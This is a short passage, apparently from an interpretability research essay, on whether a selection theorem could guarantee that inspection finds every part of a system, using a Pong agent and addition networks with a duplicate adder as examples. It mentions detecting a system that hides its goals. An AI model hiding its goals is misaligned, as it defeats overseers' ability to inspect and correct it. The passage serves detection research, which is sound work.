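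This may be an overstatement for more modest purposes, since the flaw in the Pong agent was worth finding even if the researchers missed others. But it is hard to dispute for detecting a system that hides its goals. A selection theorem could help if it listed every part that a system must have, because researchers would then know when to stop looking. Under the matching conjecture, a system has a part for each sub-problem, and the addition networks do. But they also have a second adder, so a theorem that supports a guarantee would have to establish that each sub-problem has only one part.
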